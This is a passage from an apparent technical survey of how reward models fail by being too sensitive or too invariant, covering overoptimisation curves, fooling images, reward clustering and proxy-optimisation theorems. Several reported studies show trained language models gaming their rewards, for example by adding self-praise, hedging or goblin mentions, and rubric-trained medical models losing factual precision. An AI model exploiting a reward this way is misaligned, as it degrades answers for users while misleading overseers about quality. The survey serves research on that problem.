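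$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the ordinary preference loss, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's loss, which the adversary is trained to lower. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in rebuilding $h$ from both parts, which keeps the network from discarding information. $L_{\text{KL}}$ limits how much information each part can carry.

This design has a theoretical weakness, because the loss can't distinguish a cause of preference from something that merely accompanies it. If people chose longer answers in the training data, length helps predict their choices, so the adversary pushes information about length out of the non-causal part. Only the limit on information works against the causal part's use of length.

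The method resisted misleading features better than we would expect from this argument. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones. They also added it at random to 30% of the answers in the test pairs. An ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on the main dialogue tests and CausalRM lost 1.7, compared with models trained and tested on unaltered data.

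CausalRM was also more accurate on ordinary pairs, scoring 70.1% on the main mathematics tests compared with 67.9% for the ordinary reward model. Language models trained with policy gradients solved 74.0% of the problems on those tests when CausalRM supplied the reward and 67.8% when the ordinary reward model did. The best competing method reached 72.5%. Removing the adversary lowered CausalRM's accuracy by 3.1 points and made its scores vary more with length.

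### Choosing what matters

All three methods need a way to decide which differences matter. Crome relies on a language model's list, DynaCF on handwritten rules, and CausalRM on the preference labels. A wrong decision can cause either failure. If Crome's list includes formatting where no reader cares about it, the quality pairs teach excessive sensitivity. If the list leaves out something people want, such as a warning about a drug interaction, no quality pair will teach the reward model to respond to it.

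The type of tie affects how much harm an incomplete list of attributes does. If only one of two answers has the warning, a causally aligned tie would match them on the listed attributes and label them equally good, directly teaching the reward model to ignore the warning. A tie under an unrelated question would not do this. Crome also keeps the original preference pairs, which may still show that people value the warning.

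DynaCF's rules carry a similar risk. If a rule removes a table that the user asked for, the margin should fall, but DynaCF treats the fall as a sign of a shortcut and gives the pair less weight.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, measured how incomplete edits affect text classifiers, using pairs made with Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's method of minimal label-changing edits. If every edit changes a verb, a classifier can learn that only verbs matter and miss a change from "two children" to "three children". In a simple mathematical model, they prove that training on such edits can be worse than using no edited examples. This happens when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal.

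They found the same effect in experiments on natural language inference. They trained each classifier on 1,400 examples, and the table compares ordinary examples with pairs made only by inserting words.

| Test edits | Trained on ordinary examples | Trained on insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 74.94% | 79.30% |
| Replaced words | 75.16% | 67.83% |
| Negation | 69.25% | 55.00% |

The harm was much smaller on a second task, where only 683 of the 9,427 examples were edited, and the largest loss was 2.6 points. This result is more reassuring for Crome, which also mixes edited and original pairs, though edited pairs make up most of its training set.

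*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models choose criteria for judging answers. Experts wrote a short list of yes/no criteria for each of 1,147 pairs of answers, looking only at the instructions. Model judges then compared the answers in each pair using no list, their own list or the experts' list.

| Judge | No list | Own list | Experts' list |
|---|---|---|---|
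| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The experts' lists added 22 to 28 points across the seven judges tested, and GPT-5.1 gained at least as much as the much older GPT-4o-mini. Five methods of generating lists recovered only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria. On safety questions, most judges using their own lists did worse than guessing, with 25% to 39% accuracy, while the experts' lists raised accuracy to about 90%.

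In one case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts' list included a requirement to ask for the rate. The model's list included a check of the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer that used a made-up rate of 3%.

These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs in which the worse answer looked better or the reasoning was hard to judge. Crome's list writer also sees both answers, which may help it find the relevant difference. Even so, replacing Gemini with Gemma-3-27B lowered Crome's score by 2.7 points on RewardBench and 4.8 on reWordBench, although Gemma's rewrites may also have been worse.

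An incomplete list can do more damage when it serves as the reward itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model trained to satisfy lists of criteria for medical answers. Judges using the lists preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same kind without the lists preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Training a model to satisfy an incomplete list can improve the listed qualities while harming others, such as factual precision and relevance.

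In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) use overall preferences between answers to try to recover missing criteria, and they report generally better responses. This makes the list of criteria easier to repair, but it brings back some dependence on preference data and any shortcuts in it.

Accuracy on a fixed set of answer pairs can't show whether a correction went too far. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing a bias, moving it to another feature and overcorrecting it can all produce the same scores on such a set. The paper recommends also checking the answers a language model gives after selection or training with the corrected reward model. A more direct test for the list problem, which none of these studies ran, would be to remove one attribute from Crome's list, retrain, and insert errors of that kind into good answers.

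## What optimisation does to a concept that is too sensitive

If an irrelevant feature raises a score, an optimiser can raise the score just by adding that feature. Suppose a language model writes four equally good answers to a prompt, and two of them contain the word "certainly". An excessively sensitive reward model scores those two 0.6 and the others 0.4. The average is 0.5, so policy-gradient training gives the two answers with "certainly" a weight of +0.1 and the others a weight of −0.1, and the word becomes more common.

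The problem can grow as the language model improves. Early in training, answers differ a lot in quality, and those differences mostly determine the weights. Once most answers to a prompt are equally good, irrelevant features account for most of the remaining differences in score. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, also divides each weight by the standard deviation of the scores. In the example, this gives weights of +1 and −1, which would be the same if the scores were 0.501 and 0.499.

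### Fooling images

Image classifiers provided an early demonstration. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a classifier would label with high confidence. Their evolutionary search kept the best image so far for every class and repeated three steps:

1. Pick one of the stored images and change it at random.
2. Show the new image to the classifier.
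3. If the classifier is more confident about any class than it was for that class's stored image, replace the stored image.

One version of the search started from noise and changed pixels independently. Another changed a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. Such networks tend to produce regular patterns, but visitors to a website had used them to evolve recognisable pictures, so the search could in principle have found recognisable pictures too.

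| Classifier | What the search changed | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | separate pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | regular patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | separate pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | regular patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

Most of the images looked like static or abstract patterns. The researchers called them *fooling images*. Following the gradient of the classifier's confidence also produced mostly unrecognisable images, which the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence.

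People would put both the initial noise and the final image in the garbage class, ⊥, so the classifier showed excessive sensitivity when its confidence rose to near certainty. It also showed some excessive invariance, because it ignored the absence of a whole object. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, but no starfish. Nguyen and colleagues explain that a classifier only has to tell classes apart, so the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class, not everything that normally appears with them.

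Adding fooling images to the training data as a separate class had mixed results. On MNIST, the search still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the website in the fooling class, so it had partly learned to detect the style of the patterns.

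### Robust classifiers as targets

The same kind of search gives very different pictures when the classifier has had adversarial training. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, fitted a normal distribution to the pixels of each class's training images and drew a blurry starting image from it. They then used projected gradient descent to change the image, within a distance limit, so that the classifier became more confident in that class. The results were varied and recognisable, although the ImageNet classifier had an accuracy of only 45%.

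Two automatic measures of the images' quality gave conflicting results. The images had a higher Inception Score than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time (259.0 against 233.1), but a worse Fréchet Inception Distance (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). The Inception Score is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often work on other classifiers too. The high Inception Score may therefore be another case of a search exploiting a sensitive score.

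Robust training makes a classifier ignore faint pixel patterns, so a search has to make visible changes to raise its confidence. The MNIST experiments showed that such training can also make a classifier ignore real changes. The recognisable images suggest that robust training can make a classifier a better optimisation target even if it also makes it more invariant in some respects. But Santurkar and colleagues did not measure excessive invariance, and adversarial training of this kind typically covers only imperceptible changes, which rarely alter the human label. The starting image also supplies typical colours for the class, which may hide the fact that the classifier ignores some features. In one case, a robust classifier for horses and zebras relied on the background, so the search changed the scenery instead of the animal.

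The search method also affects the resulting image. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) builds an image as a sum of layers, with resolutions from 1×1 to 224×224 pixels, and adjusts them all together. This produces natural-looking images with ordinary CLIP models, probably because faint pixel patterns no longer dominate the search. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same technique because an unconstrained search over pixels can exploit a model's quirks.

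Researchers also use robust classifiers to steer other image generators. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that this produces better images than steering with an ordinary classifier, and *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) still uses this idea. But robust classifiers are not full image generators, and Diao and Hong (2025), in *Your Classifier Can Do More*, describe adversarial training alone as lacking generative ability.

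### Overoptimisation curves

When a language model is optimised against a reward model, the true quality of its answers often rises for a while and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

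Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original language models. The average gold score, starting from 0, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{policy gradient}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so a value of $d$ corresponds to a number of candidates. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 (invented values), the curve is:

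| Candidates, $n$ | KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

The best-of-$n$ formula, chosen using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A penalty on the KL divergence worked like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given divergence.

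A fall in the gold score does not reveal which failure caused it. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus an irrelevant part $Z$ that is independent of it, and both are normally distributed. When the proxy score rises by 1, true quality rises on average by

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If $X$ has a variance of 3 and $Z$ a variance of 1, this is 0.75. A quarter of the apparent gain is false, but quality never falls. It would fall only if more of the irrelevant feature reduced quality, or if the proxy became less accurate as the answers changed.

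The researchers attribute the proxy's errors mainly to answers unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after length has stopped helping, which is excessive sensitivity. But they also say the proxy may fail to depend on relevant features, which is excessive invariance.

Later work has extended and qualified the curves:

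- *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the policy-gradient formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.
- *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an imperfect proxy need not produce a rise and fall. A proxy that adds the same constant to every score does no harm, because it ranks answers correctly. Depending on the error, quality can also keep rising, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.
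- *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the proxy's accuracy among the best answers matters more than its average error.
- Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar curve when a language model judge scored medical answers against lists of criteria. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, but a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. Ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step reduced the decline.

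Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how far it is safe to optimise with a given amount of data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the largest KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, \; K)}$$

The allowed divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the achievable gain by about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments.

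Developers can also collect new preferences and retrain the reward model as the answers change. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao, Schulman and Hilton calculate that dividing policy-gradient training into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

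### Adding a known irrelevant preference

A cleaner test of excessive sensitivity is to add an irrelevant preference to the score on purpose. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added 0.5 to a language model judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The four features were specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and on medical questions, using one feature at a time.

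The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings. Its total reward kept rising while the judge's original score levelled off or fell. The table shows results on separate tests of the same two skills.

| Training | Instruction following | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Judge without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for specific words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
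| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

With a bonus for self-praise, the model ended up worse at both tasks than before training. The only difference from the second row is the bonus, so this is good evidence that excessive sensitivity can cause harm without any added invariance.

The model began exploiting some features much sooner than others. In instruction following, exploitation began at step 116 for specific words, 301 for the format and 478 for self-praise. Early in training, the specific words appeared slightly more often in successful answers, while self-praise appeared more often in failures. A feature that accompanies good answers becomes more common as training reinforces those answers, which creates more chances for the bonus to reinforce the feature itself. In the two settings without exploitation, the model probably produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce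 it.

A similar problem affected ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to score answers with those words above other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions.

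The habit also spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI thinks later training on the model's own answers reinforced it. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the habit too. The damage was mostly to style. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that also learned an accidental preference, giving high scores to answers containing apologies.

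### A perfect ranking that separates equals

A reward model can be excessively sensitive even if it ranks every pair of unequal answers correctly. Viswanathan and colleagues prove this with a simple model of reward noise. Let $u(y)$ be the true quality of answer $y$, a whole number, so that equally good answers have the same $u$. The reward is

$$r(y) = s \, u(y) + c + \eta(y)$$

where $s$ is the average difference in reward between neighbouring quality levels, $c$ is a constant, and $\eta(y)$ is the noise, which lies between $-s/2$ and $s/2$. The noise is a fixed property of each answer, such as the effect of its tone, so a language model can learn to increase it.

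If $a$ is better than $b$, their qualities differ by at least 1, which contributes at least $s$ to the difference in reward. The noise terms differ by less than $s$, so they can't reverse the order. But if $a$ and $b$ are equally good, their rewards differ only in the noise, and two noise values are almost never identical. At zero tolerance, discriminative ability is therefore 100% and specificity is 0%.

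With a tolerance $\varepsilon$, measured in units of $s$, the two measures become

$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(a) - r(b) > \varepsilon s \mid u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

$$\text{Spec}(\varepsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \leq \varepsilon s \mid u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

If every noise value in the range is equally likely, the difference between two of them, divided by $s$, has a triangular distribution from −1 to 1, with its peak at 0. A pair of equal answers fails the test if this difference is above $\varepsilon$ or below $-\varepsilon$. Each of those tails has an area of $(1-\varepsilon)^2/2$. For answers one quality level apart, the better answer fails to win by more than the tolerance only if the difference in noise is at most $\varepsilon - 1$, a tail with an area of $\varepsilon^2/2$. So

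$$D(\varepsilon) = 1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}, \qquad \text{Spec}(\varepsilon) = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^2 = \varepsilon(2 - \varepsilon)$$

At a tolerance of 0.2, discriminative ability is $1 - 0.04/2 = 0.98$ and specificity is $0.2 \times 1.8 = 0.36$. The reward model almost always identifies the better answer, but it also rates one answer above the other in 64% of pairs where the two are equally good.

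| Tolerance | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

No tolerance gives an average above 5/6.

In this model, the highest-scoring answer is always one of the best, so a perfect search would not lower quality. Training can still do harm because it is not a perfect search. Viswanathan and colleagues focus on noise that is easier to learn than quality, so that a language model learns the rewarded tone before it learns to do the task. The limit on the noise may also not hold for unusual answers, such as one that hedges every statement.

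### Real reward models and the hedging experiment

Four reward models were tested on the ties section of RewardBench 2, where a prompt can have several right answers. Scores were rescaled for each prompt, and the tolerance was 0.10. Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 99.2% and a specificity of 42.4%. The other three had specificities of 35.4% to 45.2%. These figures depend on the assumption that all wrong answers to a prompt are equally bad. Some may be worse than others, so some of the apparent oversensitivity could be justified.

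To see whether oversensitivity damages training, they built reward models with a known preference for hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They sampled answers to instruction-following tasks and made two kinds of pairs:

| Pair | Correctness | Style | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | one right, one wrong | the same | the right one |
| Spurious | both right or both wrong | one hedged, one confident | the hedged one |

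The researchers trained two reward models, one on data with 10% spurious pairs and the other on data with 20%. No training pair ranked hedging above correctness. Even so, when the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against these reward models, its answers became more accurate at first and then less accurate.

With 20% spurious pairs, the model hedged so heavily that it did worse at the task. Its answer to one riddle was at first a casino that might possibly be a nightclub or a bar, and by step 112 it was adding "possibly" to several parts of its explanation. With 10%, accuracy still declined, but without such obvious hedging.

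### Grouping the scores

If small differences in score are mostly noise, one remedy is to replace the scores with a few levels, which Viswanathan and colleagues call *discretisation*. With only two quality levels and the bounded noise above, a threshold halfway between the two average scores gives perfect discriminative ability and perfect specificity. With normally distributed noise, which has no limit, some errors remain. If the two levels are four standard deviations apart, the formulas in the paper give:

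| Scores | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, at a tolerance of 0.2 | 98.8% | 42.8% |
| Two levels, best threshold | 95.5% | 95.6% |

In practice, nobody knows the right thresholds. The researchers estimate them for each batch of answers with *reward clustering*:

1. Score each answer four times, switching off a random 2% of the reward model's units each time. The spread of the scores gives a standard deviation.
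2. For every pair of answers, estimate the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen amount $\Delta$.
3. Group the answers so that this probability exceeds a chosen minimum for every pair within a group.
4. Rank the groups by average score and use the rank as the reward.

For Skywork V1, $\Delta$ was 10 and the minimum probability was 0.8. With these settings, if each score for the seven Wimbledon answers in the first section had a standard deviation of 1, Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh would form the top group, so these three equally correct answers would get the same reward. But Cabal and Farah, who also won, would share the bottom group with Sock and Hingis, who did not. In this example, clustering would reduce excessive sensitivity but add some excessive invariance, because it would erase the 3.4-point difference between Cabal's raw score and Sock's lower one.

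The benchmark results show the same exchange. Each cell gives the raw figure and then the clustered one.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% |

The average of the two measures improved for every model, but some models did much worse on a stricter measure, which counts a prompt as correct only if every right answer outscores every wrong one. On this measure, Skywork V1 fell from 99.0% to 74.5% and GRM from 83.3% to 35.3%. The gain for Skywork V1 is also uncertain, because an appendix to the paper gives 98.2% and 43.6% for what appear to be the same settings, which would mean that specificity hardly changed.

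In the hedging experiment, clustering reduced hedging and largely preserved task accuracy. A simpler remedy, limiting extreme scores, worked well when 10% of the pairs were spurious but failed badly at 20%.

The researchers then trained the same Llama model with the four real reward models and tested it on instruction following and two sets of mathematics problems. These are the results on MATH, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 47.2%.

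| Reward model | Raw, low KL penalty | Clustered, low KL penalty | Raw, high KL penalty | Clustered, high KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Clustering helped most with the reward models that had done the most damage. Viswanathan and colleagues report that it improved 10 of 24 comparisons by more than one standard deviation and made none significantly worse. But with only three runs, a significant loss is hard to detect. Skywork V2's fall from 51.6% to 33.4% isn't counted as significant because the clustered runs had a standard deviation of 28.3 points. In one of those runs, the model answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question.

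Clustering does not require retraining the reward model, but it made language model training about 15% slower. The researchers chose $\Delta$ and the minimum probability using only 13 handwritten prompts, and all the training results come from one base model and one algorithm, GRPO. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt and magnifies small differences between them, so clustering may help less with other training methods.

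## What optimisation does to a concept that is too invariant

An excessively invariant score can cause harm in two ways. If the score doesn't change with a feature that people care about, optimisation doesn't favour improving that feature. If improving the feature would use up something that the score rewards elsewhere, making the feature worse can raise the score.

Suppose people want answers to a medical question to include detail and a warning about side effects, but the reward model scores only the detail. A language model writes four equally detailed answers, two with the warning. All four get the same score, so each answer has a training weight of zero and warnings stay as common as before.

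Now suppose answers have a 100-word limit, so a warning leaves less room for detail. The two answers with the warning score 0.4 and the two without it score 0.6. Policy-gradient training gives the answers with the warning a weight of −0.1 and the others a weight of +0.1, so warnings become rarer. The reward model should reward detail, so this harm does not require excessive sensitivity.

### Errors that don't change the reward

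*Reward Blindness* analyses the first effect in text-to-SQL, where a language model turns a question into a database query. Developers often use an execution reward, which is 1 if the query returns the same result as a reference query and 0 otherwise. For the question "How many female students are enrolled?", a query might join an unneeded table of courses and return the right count. This query is slower and more likely to break if somebody reorganises the database, but its reward is still 1.

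The paper defines the *reward error sensitivity* (RES) of a reward $R$ to an error type $e$ as

$$\text{RES}(R, e) = \big| \, \mathbb{E}[R \mid \sigma_e = 1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \sigma_e = 0] \, \big|$$

where $\sigma_e$ is 1 if a query contains the error and 0 if it doesn't. If 20% of queries with the error return the right result and 60% of the others do, the RES is 0.4. If both figures are 60%, it is 0.

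The Reward Blindness theorem covers the second case. When the RES is 0, queries with the error and queries without it have the same average reward, which is therefore also the overall average. Policy-gradient training subtracts this average, so the average weight in both groups is zero. Training therefore does not systematically push towards or away from the error.

The error can still become more or less common by chance, or because it tends to accompany other features that affect the reward. To predict how fast an error disappears, the paper adds the assumption that the error is independent of those features. The expected change in its frequency after $T$ small training steps is then roughly

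$$-\eta \, T \, C \; \text{RES}(R, e)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $C$ is a positive constant.

A simulation of text-to-SQL training gave results that fit this formula. The simulated policy consisted of only two probabilities, which started at 20% for a join error (combining tables badly) and 30% for a predicate error (a wrong filter condition). Predicate errors changed the query's result 90% of the time, while join errors never did. After 2,000 steps of GRPO with the execution reward, the predicate error rate had fallen to 0.4% and the join error rate was still 20%.

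In another version, 30% of join errors changed the result. The execution reward lowered the join error rate to 5.4% by step 500. Adding error detectors to the reward lowered it to 2.1%. When the detectors missed 10% of errors and falsely flagged 20% of queries that had none, the rate was 3.3%. Execution still counted for half the reward, so a false alarm could not make a correct query score below a failing one.

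The simulation used no language model, and the two errors were independent by design. It therefore confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often real errors are independent of everything else that affects the reward.

### When an ignored quality gets worse

*Success conditioning* is a simpler training method in which a model learns to imitate its own successful attempts. For a single decision, *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves that the average true reward changes by

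$$\frac{\text{Cov}(A, \tilde{A})}{\tilde{V}}$$

Here $A$ is how far an answer's true reward is above or below average, $\tilde{A}$ is the same for the proxy score, and $\tilde{V}$ is the average proxy score. The same calculation works for any quality that the proxy ignores. Suppose four answers get proxy scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and people rate their clarity as 3, 5, 6 and 6. The covariance is −0.5 and the average score is 0.5, so average clarity changes by −0.5/0.5 = −1, from 5 for all four answers to 4 for the two that scored 1. If the covariance were zero, average clarity would stay the same.

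Limited resources can make the covariance negative even if it starts positive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this by describing the state of the world with $L$ attributes. True utility $U$ rises with every attribute, while the proxy rises with only some of them and is invariant to the rest. A constraint $C(s) \leq 0$ limits which states $s$ are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so lowering one attribute frees resources to raise another.

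Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The proxy is revenue plus engagement quality. The states in this table are invented:

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
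| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, the optimiser trades a little diversity and well-being for large gains in revenue and engagement. The last step raises the proxy by only 0.14 and loses 2 points of diversity and well-being, which the proxy doesn't measure.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

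### How large the loss can be

In the recommendation example, the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero, because negative values would use up resources too. The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no such limit:

- For any level of utility $u$, the states that satisfy the constraint and have a true utility of at least $u$ form a *compact* set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$.
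- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Optimising the proxy then eventually brings true utility to $u$ or below, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The states with utility of at least $u$ form a compact set, on which the proxy has a maximum. From that maximum, the optimiser can still raise the proxy by giving up some of an omitted attribute, so the highest proxy scores lie outside the set, where utility is below $u$. This argument works for every $u$, but a lower $u$ may require an attribute that can fall further.

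*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) gives a simple example in which true utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$, and the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \leq 20$. The example can show the effect of the lowest possible value of $y$, which Neth sets at 0. The other two rows extend the example.

| Lowest possible $y$ | Final $x$ | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
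| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

However far $y$ falls, $x$ can never exceed 4.32. The optimiser keeps giving up more of $y$ for ever smaller gains in $x$.

Neth uses the first row to argue that the theorem does not show that optimising a proxy is harmful in general. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 when optimisation starts from $x = y = 3$, but rises from 4 to 4.25 when it starts from $x = y = 2$, because $y$ can't fall below 0. Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit, even though optimisation can lead to the same poor state under such a function. These objections mainly affect the claim of unlimited loss. The result that omitted attributes fall to their lowest values does not need compactness.

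Including every attribute in the proxy may not be enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that increase with everything people value but weigh those things against each other differently than people do. In its restaurant example, an AI system's proxy increases with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, yet the system can score highest by buying the cheapest ingredients and giving up satisfaction completely. The paper proves that such proxies exist under certain conditions, but not that training is likely to produce one.

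### Losses in trained systems

A medical language model in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* showed this kind of loss after real training. It got better at satisfying its lists of criteria, but its factual precision declined. This is good evidence that a measured score can improve while other qualities get worse, but the study didn't isolate excessive invariance, and the judges may also have rewarded irrelevant features of the answers.

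Scores can also miss diversity, because a score given to one picture at a time doesn't measure whether a generator makes nearly the same picture every time. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) describes a trade-off between diversity and quality in image generators trained with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for such models. Reward variance shrank during training, which the paper links to a tendency towards repetitive output.

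### Protecting what the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider three remedies. The simplest is to hold constant every attribute that the proxy omits. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, but developers would have to protect many attributes that they may not be able to list.

Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly. For each attribute, a person divides the utility that a small increase would add by the resources it would use. In the first state of the recommendation example, this ratio is 0.25 for revenue, 0.17 for engagement quality and 0.08 for the other two, so the original proxy is a good choice. When all four attributes reach 5, every ratio is 0.1, so the person should stop the optimiser.

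This works only if the optimiser doesn't waste resources. If it might destroy any amount of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, then in the worst case the best choice is to switch it off immediately. People must also be able to change the proxy, and must do so before conditions change too much.

The third remedy combines the other two. At each step, the proxy contains only the attributes with the highest and lowest ratios, and everything else stays fixed. Under standard assumptions about the shapes of $U$ and $C$, repeating this step leads to the best possible state.

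### Scores that barely vary

Excessive invariance can also slow learning when a reward model ranks every answer correctly. If a good answer scores 0.501 and a bad one 0.499, the order is right but the difference is tiny. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that policy-gradient training is slow when the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores across a language model's own answers to a prompt, is low. The time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

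$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by 10.

To test this, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters against several rewards on a common scale. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. One reward kept ArmoRM's ranking but moved its scores closer together. Accuracy in this table is the share of pairs of the language model's own answers that each reward ranked correctly.

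| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the language model's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

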